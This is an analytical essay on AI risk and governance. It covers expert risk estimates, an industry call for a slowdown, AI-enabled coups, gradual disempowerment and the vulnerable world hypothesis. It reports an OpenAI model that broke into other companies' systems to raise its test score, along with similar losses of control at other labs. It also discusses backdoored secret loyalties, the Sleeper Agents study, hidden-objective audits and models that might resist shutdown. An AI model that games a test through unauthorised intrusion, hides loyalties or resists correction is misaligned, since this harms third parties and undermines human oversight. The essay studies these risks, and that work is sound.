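In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much difference action would make. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks. Experts estimated the severity only of risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from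 34 to 163.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable but harder to count, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Each expert did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations take no new measures against the risks of AI, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

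| Risk | Chance of catastrophe under business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5 per cent | 12 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 per cent | 12 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Concentration of power | 18.0 per cent | 11 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6 per cent | 7 per cent | 58 per cent |

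One of the 24 risks was governance failure, which the researchers defined as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. The panel's average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from this cause was about 14 per cent under business as usual. One participant put it at 40 per cent, arguing that poor governance leads directly to racing and unsafe deployment. If that is right, the risks overlap heavily, and adding up their probabilities would count some catastrophes two or three times.

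The difference between the two scenarios is in effect an estimate of an inaction failure, because it compares what governments were doing with something close to the best feasible policy. The experts thought that affordable measures would remove around half of the danger from racing and from dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues warn that larger risks can fall further because they start higher. That can't be the whole explanation, because competitive dynamics started lower than the other three risks in the table and fell by at least as many points. The experts may have thought that rules work well against racing, as Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict.

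The probabilities deserve less trust. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasting, who tend to give lower probabilities to extreme outcomes. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. Of those who gave a location, 79 per cent were in Europe or North America. The description of pragmatic mitigations was so short that each expert may have imagined a different set of policies, and nobody asked them which policies would work. Given the size of the sample, even the average for competitive dynamics could plausibly lie between 12 and 21.6 per cent.

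The definition of catastrophe also covers very different events. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, and one bad cyberattack might cause it. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The Delphi figures therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of extinction, but they do show that specialists in these risks think much of the danger can be avoided at a reasonable cost.

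### The companies ask for a slower pace

The experts finished their last round in November 2025. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of other companies on its own, including those of Modal Labs. The best-known target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In an August letter to three company heads, the American senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote that Anthropic and Meta had since reviewed their records and reported similar losses of control.

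Later in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). The frontier here means the most capable models. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one. They explained that competition pressured every company and country not to slow down alone.

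Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" so that work on safety could keep up (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Within nine hours, Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with the direction he proposed.

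*Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) describes a plan to give independent evaluators offices, badges and laptops inside AI companies, so that they could watch safety work as employees do. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to providing this access. Under the plan, democratic governments would help the companies coordinate, then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Some other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that companies could not ensure safety on their own.

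Amodei admitted that China limits the plan. If American companies slow down by more than their lead, he wrote, Chinese projects will overtake them. Armstrong and colleagues had reached nearly the same conclusion with s = Δ/e, in which the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Companies can also use a lead only once. Suppose American companies could reach some level of capability in 12 months and Chinese companies in 18. The Americans could take six extra months to make their systems safer, but they would then have no lead left for the next level. To slow down for longer without being overtaken, they would need China's agreement.

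David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". His suspicion is reasonable, because Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups would struggle. Companies may also prefer a rule they helped write over the bans that politicians such as Sanders want.

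But his test can't distinguish a sincere company from a cynical one. In the race model, a team that wants everyone to be safe still cuts corners if it has to act alone, because its restraint would mostly help a less careful rival win. The rules that companies support would be better evidence. A company trying to keep out competitors would favour paperwork that is expensive for small firms. One worried about its own models would accept rules that hurt the largest developers most, such as limits on the most powerful systems or a government's right to stop a release.

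### Proposals, a bill and the United Nations

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, The Next Web reported. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. The requirement that the risk be imminent matters most if AI advances as fast as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says, because by the time a government could prove that a catastrophe was about to happen, it might have very little time to prevent it. But a looser standard would let officials block a harmless model, or a competitor of a company they favoured.

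On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to cooperate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily manipulate it.

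Cooperation may depend on how a limit on AI is defined and measured. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups that knew the threshold for catastrophe usually avoided it, while groups that did not know the threshold never avoided it. Nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before it becomes uncontrollable. An agreed limit, even a partly arbitrary one, would give companies a definite line to stay behind. It would work only if everybody measured their distance from it in the same way, so a measure that companies can manipulate might be worse than none.

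The United Nations has moved more slowly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can make binding rules. At a separate conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not yet decided whether it will be binding.

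### Does it take a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, once the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore.

Some past cases support this. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt two treaties, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders and banned most nuclear tests.

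Governments sometimes act without a crisis, however, as they did when they banned biological weapons in 1972. A crisis also doesn't guarantee that they will reach an agreement. Covid-19 was far deadlier than Chernobyl, and governments still haven't finished the Pandemic Agreement. In the treaties that followed Chernobyl, governments mainly agreed to share information and help each other, whereas the pandemic negotiators have to divide up something valuable. Countries that joined a treaty to slow AI would have to give up an economic and military advantage, so it would probably be at least as hard to conclude as the pandemic one, even after a disaster.

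The events of 2026 are a small test of the thesis. The sponsors of three American state laws on AI safety called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Altman began to talk about a slower pace after the Hugging Face breach, and two months later the heads of four rival companies agreed on the need for one. An incident that killed nobody seems to have changed some powerful people's minds, although approaching elections and existing public worry may also have influenced them. It changed what people said much more than what the law required, but supporters of the crisis-first view can fairly answer that the incident was too small.

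Waiting for a crisis before regulating AI is risky because the crisis would have to be bad enough to move governments, but not so bad that they could no longer respond. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a serious AI disaster in the next decade, and that one such disaster in 20 would be beyond recovery. Waiting would then mean accepting a 2.5 per cent chance of a disaster beyond recovery. If early rules prevented even a fifth of all such disasters, they would cut that risk by half a percentage point and also prevent some of the harm from recoverable disasters. Frightened governments may also make bad laws, or use the emergency to take powers they will not give back.

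In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, call on governments to act now. They point out that people have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and say that we must do the same for AI. Their examples show that rivals can agree on rules and check that others follow them, but are less useful as precedents for acting early. Governments negotiated the nuclear treaties after Hiroshima, and smallpox had killed people for centuries before anyone organised a worldwide campaign against it. The ozone treaty is a better precedent because governments signed it before most of the harm had occurred, though the Antarctic ozone hole had already alarmed them.

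The Chernobyl treaties suggest how both views could be partly right. Governments finished them in five months largely because they could take most of the text from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Few governments had shown much interest in making those guidelines binding until the accident created the political will. For AI, governments could start work now on rules for reporting incidents, procedures for inspecting companies and a measure of capability that developers can't easily manipulate. None of these requires any country to slow down first, and China and the United States could both take part without giving up a lead.

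## Advanced AI when governance makes matters worse

Rules for inspecting AI companies would give governments more power over AI. Some governments would misuse that power, and others might make matters worse while trying to prevent harm. A leader could use AI to seize control of a state, citizens could slowly lose influence over a state that no longer depended on them, and clumsy safety rules could make AI more dangerous.

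### Coups without soldiers

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got past them and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, about two and a half hours after it began. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

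In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone who wanted to seize or keep power has always needed many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. They think AI could remove this protection. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson distinguished a military coup, in which part of the armed forces takes over the state, from an executive coup, in which a leader already in office removes the checks on their own power. Either would need far fewer people if machines could do the work of soldiers and officials.

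Suppose a coup needs 500 people, and each has a 99 per cent chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all 500 will cooperate is 0.7 per cent. But 500 copies of one AI model would probably all decide the same way, so the chance that all of them would cooperate is close to 99 per cent. Real soldiers don't decide independently, because each wants to end up on the winning side, so plotters often seize the broadcasting station first to persuade them that the coup is succeeding. Identical copies could also protect democracy, because if developers trained the model to refuse, that training would apply to all 500 copies.

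Davidson and colleagues describe three changes that would make coups easier. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. People inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models, which might pass every test, be deployed by the military and act on that loyalty only when the time came for a coup. A few people could also keep exclusive access to an AI far better than any other at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain enough power for a coup.

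Secret loyalties are technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

The other two changes depend on conditions that may never hold. Replacing an army requires machines that can guard buildings, repair vehicles and carry supplies as well as fly drones. Sole use of a superior AI requires a long lead over competitors, and a coup leader whose rivals were only a few months behind would have little time to act.

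The historical record is somewhat reassuring too. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Davidson and colleagues can answer that every coup in that record needed people, so the record is a poor guide if AI removes that need. But this doesn't show that AI will remove it. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed still gave catastrophic concentration of power an 18 per cent chance within five years, or 11 per cent with affordable precautions.

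### Safeguards and their costs

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to forbid their models from helping with a coup and to enforce the rule even against their own executives. They also want developers to check models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects, and buy AI for the armed forces from more than one supplier.

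Some evidence suggests that the checks could work. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth failed because it could only talk to the model, without access to its inner workings or training data. Auditors would therefore need much more access than customers have. Somebody planning a coup would also probably hide a model's loyalty more carefully than the researchers hid the objective.

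Using several suppliers reduces the risk of a coup only if no single supplier's systems could carry one out alone. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 5 per cent chance of being secretly disloyal. If a coup needs all three, the chance that all are disloyal is about one in 8,000. If any one of them is enough, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single supplier.

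A company's own rules also have limited force against a government. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. If a company refuses to let its model be used in a coup, the leader can look for a more willing supplier. Only a law could bind every supplier, and the legislature would have to pass it while the leader still needed its consent.

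Safeguards against coups may also conflict with safeguards against AI takeover. A model that refuses orders it considers illegitimate is less useful to a dictator, but it might also resist when its developers have good reason to shut it down. In *AI-enabled coups*, an Alignment Forum discussion of the paper, one participant noted that the conflict matters a great deal to anyone who thinks a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. On that view, a safeguard that cut the chance of a coup by five percentage points but raised the chance of an AI takeover by one point would do more harm than good. Audits avoid the conflict because they can uncover a model's own dangerous aims as well as its loyalty to a plotter.

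AI-enabled coups and AI takeovers may also be linked. The LessWrong copy of the discussion *AI-enabled coups* includes the argument that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. If so, preventing coups would also prevent some AI takeovers.

### A state that no longer needs its people

A state could also stop serving its people without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, staff the army and the civil service, and obey most laws voluntarily. Even dictators therefore have some reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that people overlook it because no state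 has ever been without it. Co-author David Duvenaud went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, calling liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

Suppose a government depends on workers for 80 of the 100 it collects in taxes. The workers demand a reform that would cost the government 5, and threaten a strike that would cost it a tenth of the taxes they pay, or 8. The government gives in because the reform costs less than the strike. If AI companies later pay 80 and workers only 20, the same strike would cost 2, and the government could ignore it even though the constitution and everyone's right to vote had not changed.

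The process could begin in the economy. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output pays for labour, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending, so most production depends on what people can do and what they want. Companies that replaced workers with cheaper AI would undercut those that didn't. As wages shrank, the AI companies would have more money for lobbying and advertising, while AI systems wrote and recommended more of what people read and watched. Voters might come to welcome the change, and fear of falling behind rival states would give governments their own reason to allow it. AI surveillance and policing could then make protest ineffective.

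Each step might look like progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect that crime and petty corruption could fall and public services could improve while citizens' influence declined. Politicians would still make the decisions, but AI systems would recommend laws, draft them and interpret them.

The obvious remedies could move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, people would depend on the state more than it depended on them. If it regulated AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, officials would gain influence over what people read. Giving voters more direct power over the state would leave it more exposed to whatever shaped their opinions. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

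As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, dependence on AI wouldn't by itself make the loss permanent, because people routinely delegate decisions and later change the arrangement.

### What oil states suggest

The closest existing comparison is with states funded mainly by oil instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments can ignore most of their people and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

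That paper also says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent a lot of oil money to keep citizens comfortable. This suggests that people with little political influence may still live quite well, for as long as the ruler chooses.

Norway was already a democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. This supports the advice to legislate early, since institutions that exist before the money arrives seem better able to survive it. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so we can't learn from Norway what would happen if the government didn't need them to.

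### Could voters and owners keep control?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers that people "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Pensioners are good evidence for this view, because pensions would be much smaller if governments responded only to people whose work they needed. Most pensioners have stopped working and have little power to strike, yet the United States spends more than a third of its federal budget on Social Security and Medicare, largely because older people vote.

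The comparison is imperfect. Workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire, whereas the owners of AI companies wouldn't expect to become unemployed citizens. Votes also change things only if officials, courts and police carry them out. If those institutions still employed people who took the law seriously, voting would keep much of its power. A legal requirement to keep people in those jobs might therefore protect voters more than an extra referendum would.

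Alaska shows that voters can strongly defend a payment and still depend on the state to keep making it. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. But in 2016 the governor roughly halved the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical response on the Alignment Forum, argues that ownership would protect at least some people. If AI systems earned no wages, all the income from their work would go to their owners. If they did earn wages, competition between easily copied AI systems might keep those wages low, and governments could tax them. People with money would also decide which AI-made films and news succeeded. On this view, power would most likely become concentrated in a few owners and officials,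 rather than everyone losing it. The response estimates that a world where developers have worked out how to make AI do what people want, but everyone still loses power, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals.

This objection is persuasive about the few dozen people who run leading states and companies. If reliable AI advisers warned them that they were about to lose control, they would have strong reasons to cooperate and few parties to persuade. The objection is much less reassuring for everyone else, because rule by a handful of owners would still be harmful governance for most citizens. Many people own hardly any shares, and those who own some rely on the state to protect their property. If they lost it, those with no useful skills would have no wage to fall back on, unlike workers who lose their savings.

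The response also suggests waiting, because a slow process leaves time to understand it and to use AI to find remedies. Waiting makes sense for remedies that will still be available later, but not for taxes and voting safeguards, which are easiest to secure while governments still need their citizens.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the slow scenarios leave out opposition. The feedback in them only strengthens the trend, whereas people who expect to lose their livelihoods organise, strike and vote for different parties. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. Such an upheaval would make a smooth, unnoticed decline less likely, but it could also give a leader a pretext for an executive coup.

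### A model of short-sighted government

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Subramanyam Sahoo, 2026) tries to explain how governments would lose the ability to question AI. Policy myopia means attending to visible crises and neglecting slower dangers, as American presidents did when they spent far more on disaster relief than on preparedness. Sahoo expects this to get worse once AI systems as capable as people choose which information officials see, because systems that compete for attention favour whatever is most alarming. Officials would hurry from one crisis to the next and hand more decisions to AI because it was faster, and experts in prevention would leave. The systems would keep applying the values of the time they were built, and nobody would have the skill to correct them.

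The paper turns part of this into an equation for C, an institution's capacity to challenge and change what AI recommends:

C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − α)

D is the share of decisions that officials leave to AI without deliberating themselves, and δ is the capacity lost through this delegation. α is the capacity lost through disuse, and applies only in years when the institution doesn't exercise its judgement. As capacity, C, falls, officials delegate more, so the decline speeds up. Below some threshold, rebuilding the institution would cost more than any government would pay.

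| Scenario | δ | α | Greatest possible loss per year | Years until recovery becomes infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.03 | 0.02 | 5 per cent | 40 to 50 |
| Middle | 0.08 | 0.09 | 17 per cent | 15 to 20 |
| Fast | 0.15 | 0.15 | 30 per cent | 8 to 12 |

In the simulations, ordinary remedies such as a formal right to challenge AI decisions delayed the threshold from about 18 years to about 25. Sahoo warns that such procedures could even do harm by making automated decisions look legitimate when challenges almost never succeed. Prevention budgets that were protected during crises delayed the threshold to about 38 years. Only a thorough redesign, which also reserved some decisions for people and limited money flowing between business and politics, kept capacity from collapsing.

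Under this equation, capacity can only stay level or fall, however many people a government trains, because every term in the bracket subtracts from 1. Changing δ and α only changes the speed of the decline, so it means little that all three scenarios end the same way. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under the full redesign. That is impossible under this equation, so the simulation must include something the equation leaves out.

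Adding a term for training changes the result. If an institution loses 17 per cent of its capacity each year, as in the middle scenario, but training restores a tenth of its missing capacity each year, capacity settles at 37 per cent of its full level instead of approaching zero. That may or may not be enough for the institution to challenge an AI's advice, but the answer would depend on evidence about training rather than on the form of the equation.

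The numbers are also weakly supported. Sahoo took δ and α from research on subjects such as factory outsourcing and prison privatisation. The paper also supports a loss of 10 to 15 per cent a year by citing an experiment that found people's ability to correct an AI fell by 10 to 15 per cent a month.

Sahoo tested the idea on the US federal budget. By the paper's count, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. The paper describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The percentages fit better as shares of combined spending on prevention and emergencies, which would then total about $175 billion in both years. Even if the dollar figures are correct, advanced AI had nothing to do with most of the decline.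 The case suggests that crises crowd out prevention, but it isn't evidence of whether officials would lose control to AI.

A paper by a single author can still be useful if others can test its claim. Sahoo suggests several measures, including how often officials reject AI advice and how long experts stay in prevention work. Until someone collects these data in several countries, the paper's account of how citizens might lose control remains a hypothesis, and its figure of 15 to 20 years shouldn't count as a forecast.

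### A pause and the jump after it

Governments can also do harm with rules meant to keep AI safe. Liu and colleagues warned that public anxiety about AI could produce rushed and counterproductive regulation. The best-known argument of this kind is Nora Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), written after an open letter called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. Belrose argued that safety researchers need the latest models to work on, and that AI would advance abruptly when the halt ended.

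The leap could happen because a ban on larger training runs wouldn't stop other improvements. Suppose that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing. After a two-year ban, the same budget would buy the equivalent of about 18 times as much computing (3 × 3 × 1.4 × 1.4). A company could take that whole step in a single training run, with no chance to study the models in between.

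Without the ban, progress would probably have been greater still. If budgets had also tripled each year, training would have grown about 159-fold in effective terms over the two years. The pause therefore leaves the world with less capable AI than it would have had, but a more sudden change at the end. Governments could avoid most of the suddenness by raising the limit in stages. Four steps, each slightly more than a doubling, would cover the 18-fold increase and leave time for tests after each one. Staged limits would work only if governments could resist pressure to lift them all at once.

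No government has halted frontier AI, so the evidence comes from other technologies. Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which a technology leapt ahead after a delay and found no clear example. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different species. Work resumed in 1976 under strict American guidelines, which officials relaxed over the following years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. This is a good precedent for a gradual restart, but it is weaker evidence about AI because biologists could not accumulate two years of progress and apply it all in one experiment.

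### Licences that protect the largest companies

Start-ups would struggle with complex certification because much of its cost is fixed. A $20 million licence would equal 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40 per cent for one that takes in $50 million.

Something like this happened after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors a week later. The market had become 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google had gained share. Websites apparently dropped smaller suppliers because the largest looked like the safest choice.

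The usual reply is to exempt small companies. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This protects start-ups, but as algorithms improve, a smaller company may eventually build a dangerous model that these duties don't cover. A threshold based on tested capabilities would cover such models, but small companies would have to pay for the tests.

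China's experience suggests that requiring official approval need not reduce a market to a few firms. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. But many were modest products, and the checks dealt largely with political content, so the Chinese case is weak evidence of how a costly safety licence would affect the developers of the most powerful models.

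Concentration may have some safety benefit, because a race with fewer teams is usually less reckless in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. But it also leaves fewer independent groups with strong AI, which is one of the conditions Davidson and colleagues fear most. A government that licensed only two or three companies would need to make sure that outsiders could use and inspect their best systems.

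### Work that moves abroad or into secret

Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more a restriction costs, the more people will try to get around it. If only some countries limited AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries with the strongest economies might be those whose citizens had the least influence.

In one small test, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools that disguise a user's location, so the ban did more to change how people reached ChatGPT than to stop them from using it.

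American limits on selling advanced chips to China have had a larger effect, but they too have led to smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. Smuggled chips cost more and are harder to assemble into one large data centre, so the limits still slow some projects. But the government also doesn't know where the smuggled chips are, which would make a future agreement harder to verify.

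Research that moves because of strict rules doesn't always go somewhere less careful. In 1978 American guidelines required the strictest containment for cloning human genes. Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had no suitable laboratory at home, so they tried to clone the human insulin gene at Porton Down, a British military research site with the right facilities. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated their samples. The company Genentech, meanwhile, had succeeded in California with synthetic DNA. The guidelines rewarded this method with lighter rules because regulators considered it less risky.

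A large market can also make its rules hard to escape. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on sale in the EU, wherever their developers train them. A company that moves its data centres abroad must still comply unless it gives up its European customers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for such models in 2025. Meta refused to sign. In 2024 it had said it would withhold a new model from Europe because the rules were unpredictable, but it did not leave the European market. Early experience suggests that Europeans may get some products late or not at all, which is a real loss, but it hasn't shown developers generally moving to countries with lax rules.

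The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If it slowed commercial developers but not the developers of these exempt systems, armies and intelligence services would have a larger share of the most powerful AI. Outsiders would find their systems the hardest to check for secret loyalties, and a leader planning a coup would need little besides those systems.

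## Whether preventing catastrophe requires dangerous power

The remedies described so far, such as treaties, licences and audits, would leave governments with roughly the powers they have now. But Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some future invention might make civilisation impossible to protect without far more surveillance and a far stronger world authority than anyone has yet built, though a lasting tyranny would need the same powers.

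### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

His main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. But suppose that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to set one off. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have made the same discovery. A government could have closed every physics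 department, but people would have tried to guess why. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, though probably only after several cities had burned.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing things that nearly everybody condemns, and states can't reliably solve global coordination problems when their vital security is at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

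Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. The historical record is slight evidence against it. If an invention had caused extinction, nobody would be here to discuss it, but most people would survive the loss of 15 per cent, and no invention has yet caused such a loss. That suggests such inventions have been rare, though it is weaker evidence about fields as new as synthetic biology.

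### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that the enemy can't answer |
| 2b | A great many people gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up | A climate several times as sensitive to carbon dioxide as the real one |
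| 0 | Well-meaning people go ahead with something whose danger they have missed | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

A Type-1 danger could ruin civilisation even if no one person could do so alone. If one person in a million would use an easily made bomb, there are about 8,000 such people worldwide, and each would need to destroy only one city.

During the Cold War, each superpower could expect the other's submarines to retaliate after any attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have survived, and fear alone could have started a war that neither side wanted. Better domestic policing would do little about this Type-2a danger.

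The Type-0 danger has a partial precedent in the American Castle Bravo test of 1954. Physicists predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky they made their mistake in this calculation and not in the wartime one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

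### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe. Governments can try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This gains time but doesn't solve the problem if attack remains easier than defence.

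Changing people's motives would do little to reduce Type-1 dangers. Suppose that devastation requires between 1 and 10,000 willing attackers, and that nobody knows even the order of magnitude, so that 1 to 10 is as likely as 1,000 to 10,000. Halving the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 helps only if the required number lies between those two figures. The reduction therefore removes about 8 per cent of the risk, in line with Bostrom's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent.

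To show what extremely effective policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around their neck that has cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He calls the device a "freedom tag", an Orwellian name meant to remind readers of the other ways it could be used.

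Policing by states can't restrain the states themselves, so preventing dangers of Types 2a and 2b requires an authority that can make every state disarm or cut its emissions. Some dangers would require both policing by states and an authority over them. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everyone else, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one dominant superpower could supply the necessary authority by imposing its will in an emergency.

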